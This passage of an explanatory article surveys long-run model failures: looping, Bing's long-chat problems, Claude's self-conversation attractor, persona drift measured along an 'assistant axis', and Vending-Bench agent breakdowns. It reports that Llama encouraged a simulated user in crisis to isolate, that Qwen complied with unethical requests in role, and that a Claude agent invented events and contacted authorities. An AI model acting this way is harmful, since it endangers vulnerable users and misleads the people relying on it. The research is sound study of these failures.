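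The hosted models looped least, but none avoided looping entirely. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the LoopBench problems when it reasoned first and 6.7% when it didn't. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 5.3% and 7.4%. Both models date from 2025, so the leading models of 2026 may loop at different rates.

### Long conversations

In a conversation, a model can go wrong by following the user's text as well as its own. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine. After the first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* (2023) reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or give replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. The company suspected that very long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

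In a second post under the same title, Microsoft limited each session to five questions and replies, after which the user had to start again with an empty context. It added that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, but neither post gives the share of long chats that went wrong. The limit doesn't show what caused the trouble, because clearing the context would help whether the cause was the model's own words, the user's words or the amount of text.

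It is easier to see what a model does with its own output when no human is in the conversation. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which covers the model's tests and risks, describes 200 conversations in which two copies of the model talked to each other for 30 turns with no set task. The conversations tended to start with questions about what it is like to be an AI, then move to consciousness and later to spiritual themes. Some ended in short lines of gratitude and strings of emojis. One fell into a repetition loop and contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

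Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, an "attractor" because conversations kept reaching it from different starting points. The company says it didn't intentionally train the model to do this. Even in automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, it reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. One of these interactions began with plans for a criminal network and ended with a few words of Zen Buddhism. The behavior resembles that of the over-trained OpenAI model that steered every story to a wedding party.

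*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that tuning gave Claude a slight bias towards spiritual themes, which is too weak to notice in a single reply but grows as the model builds on its own output. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the odds of a spiritual turn start at 1 to 99 and each exchange multiplies them by 1.2, the probability is 2.5% after five exchanges and 71% after thirty.

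If this is right, self-conversation amplifies whatever leaning a model has, and models with different training should end up on different topics, as they appear to do. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topic for several Claude models in the same set-up. It was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%), and performativity for Opus 4.6 (46%).

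These figures are counts of topics, not of conversations that became incoherent. We also can't use them to separate the effects of tuning from those of pretraining, because the comparison includes no base models. Training data probably contains few conversations between two assistants with nothing to do, and that unfamiliarity may matter more than the number of turns.

### Drift away from the assistant role

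Anthropic researchers and their collaborators have since measured drift in models' internal activations as well as in their text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three tuned open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, such as a jester, a lawyer and a ghost. For each model, they subtracted its average activations when playing the characters from its average activations when answering as itself. The difference is a direction in the model's activations, and a response's position along it indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual assistant character.

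They then ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, with another language model playing the user. All three models stayed close to the assistant role while helping with code and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one case, Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user in a mental health crisis to withdraw from the world.

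This drift doesn't seem to be a simple build-up of the model's own errors. The content of the user's latest message predicted much of the variation in the position of the next response (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction). Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. However, the user was replying to the model, so the model could still cause its own drift by influencing what the user says. A test that kept the user's messages fixed and altered the model's earlier replies would separate the user's influence from the model's.

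The models could also recover, which exposure bias in its worst form does not allow. Qwen started one conversation in the role of a broker dealing in inside information and at first complied with unethical requests. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues prevented the activations from falling below a typical level along the axis. The models then gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that asked them to play a dangerous character, and their scores on four tests of ability did not fall. When they replayed the worst conversations with the same user messages and this limit in place, the models no longer encouraged delusions or isolation. These results are stronger evidence than the drift measurements alone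 because they show that a model's position on the axis affects what it writes.

The axis exists in some form before tuning. In base models, the same direction makes helpful characters such as consultants and coaches more likely. This suggests that tuning moves a model to one end of an existing range but holds it there only loosely. Pushing Llama and Gemma far towards the other end produced mystical, poetic prose. Claude's spiritual conversations might therefore also involve leaving the assistant role, but nobody has measured Claude's activations in this experiment. Tuned models can also revert to text like a base model's, such as an unrelated web page, but these conversations were not a test of that.

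The three models are much less capable than frontier models, and Lu and colleagues tested them without reasoning. In some conversations, the simulated users were also meant to bring out drift, so the results don't show how often real conversations drift.

### Breakdowns in long tasks

Even a 30,000-token solution is short compared with the work developers now give to agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly and let it use tools. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent began with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the takings. A run could last 2,000 messages and usually used about 25 million tokens. Each model had five runs, and one person did the task once for comparison.

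| | Average final worth | Worst run | Part of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

On average, the best model did better than the person, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that broke down, and few of those recovered. Such variation between runs is typical of compounding errors.

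Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run shows how a breakdown can develop. The agent believed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, so its attempts to fill the machine failed. It then wrongly decided that ten days without sales meant the end of the business, when the rule concerned ten days of unpaid fees. It wrote urgent messages to executives who didn't exist and announced that it was closing down. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it thought the charges were wrongful because the business had closed, and it tried to contact the FBI.

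This is very close to the snowballing that Zhang, Press and colleagues found in short answers. The simulation kept charging the fee, which was evidence against the agent's false beliefs, but the agent fitted that evidence into its story. It failed to recover even though it had a better chance than a base model inventing a biography, which never receives such corrections.

Total length alone probably didn't cause the breakdowns. The model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of the history at each step and could save notes in a separate store. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between when the breakdowns happened and when this window filled up. A job that goes on for months of simulated time could still be unlike anything in the model's training, even when each window is an ordinary length. It is impossible to tell whether tuning played a part, because a base model can't do the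 task well enough to compare.

Longer tests will find more breakdowns even if the risk per day stays the same, as with independent errors in a text. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, reports that Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and that its Arena version has several agents competing with one machine each. The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so their results are a poor guide to how today's agents would do over that year. *AutoVend* also points out that a final balance reveals little about why an agent got that result. An agent may end up with little money because it lost track of what it was doing or because it set its prices too high from the first day.
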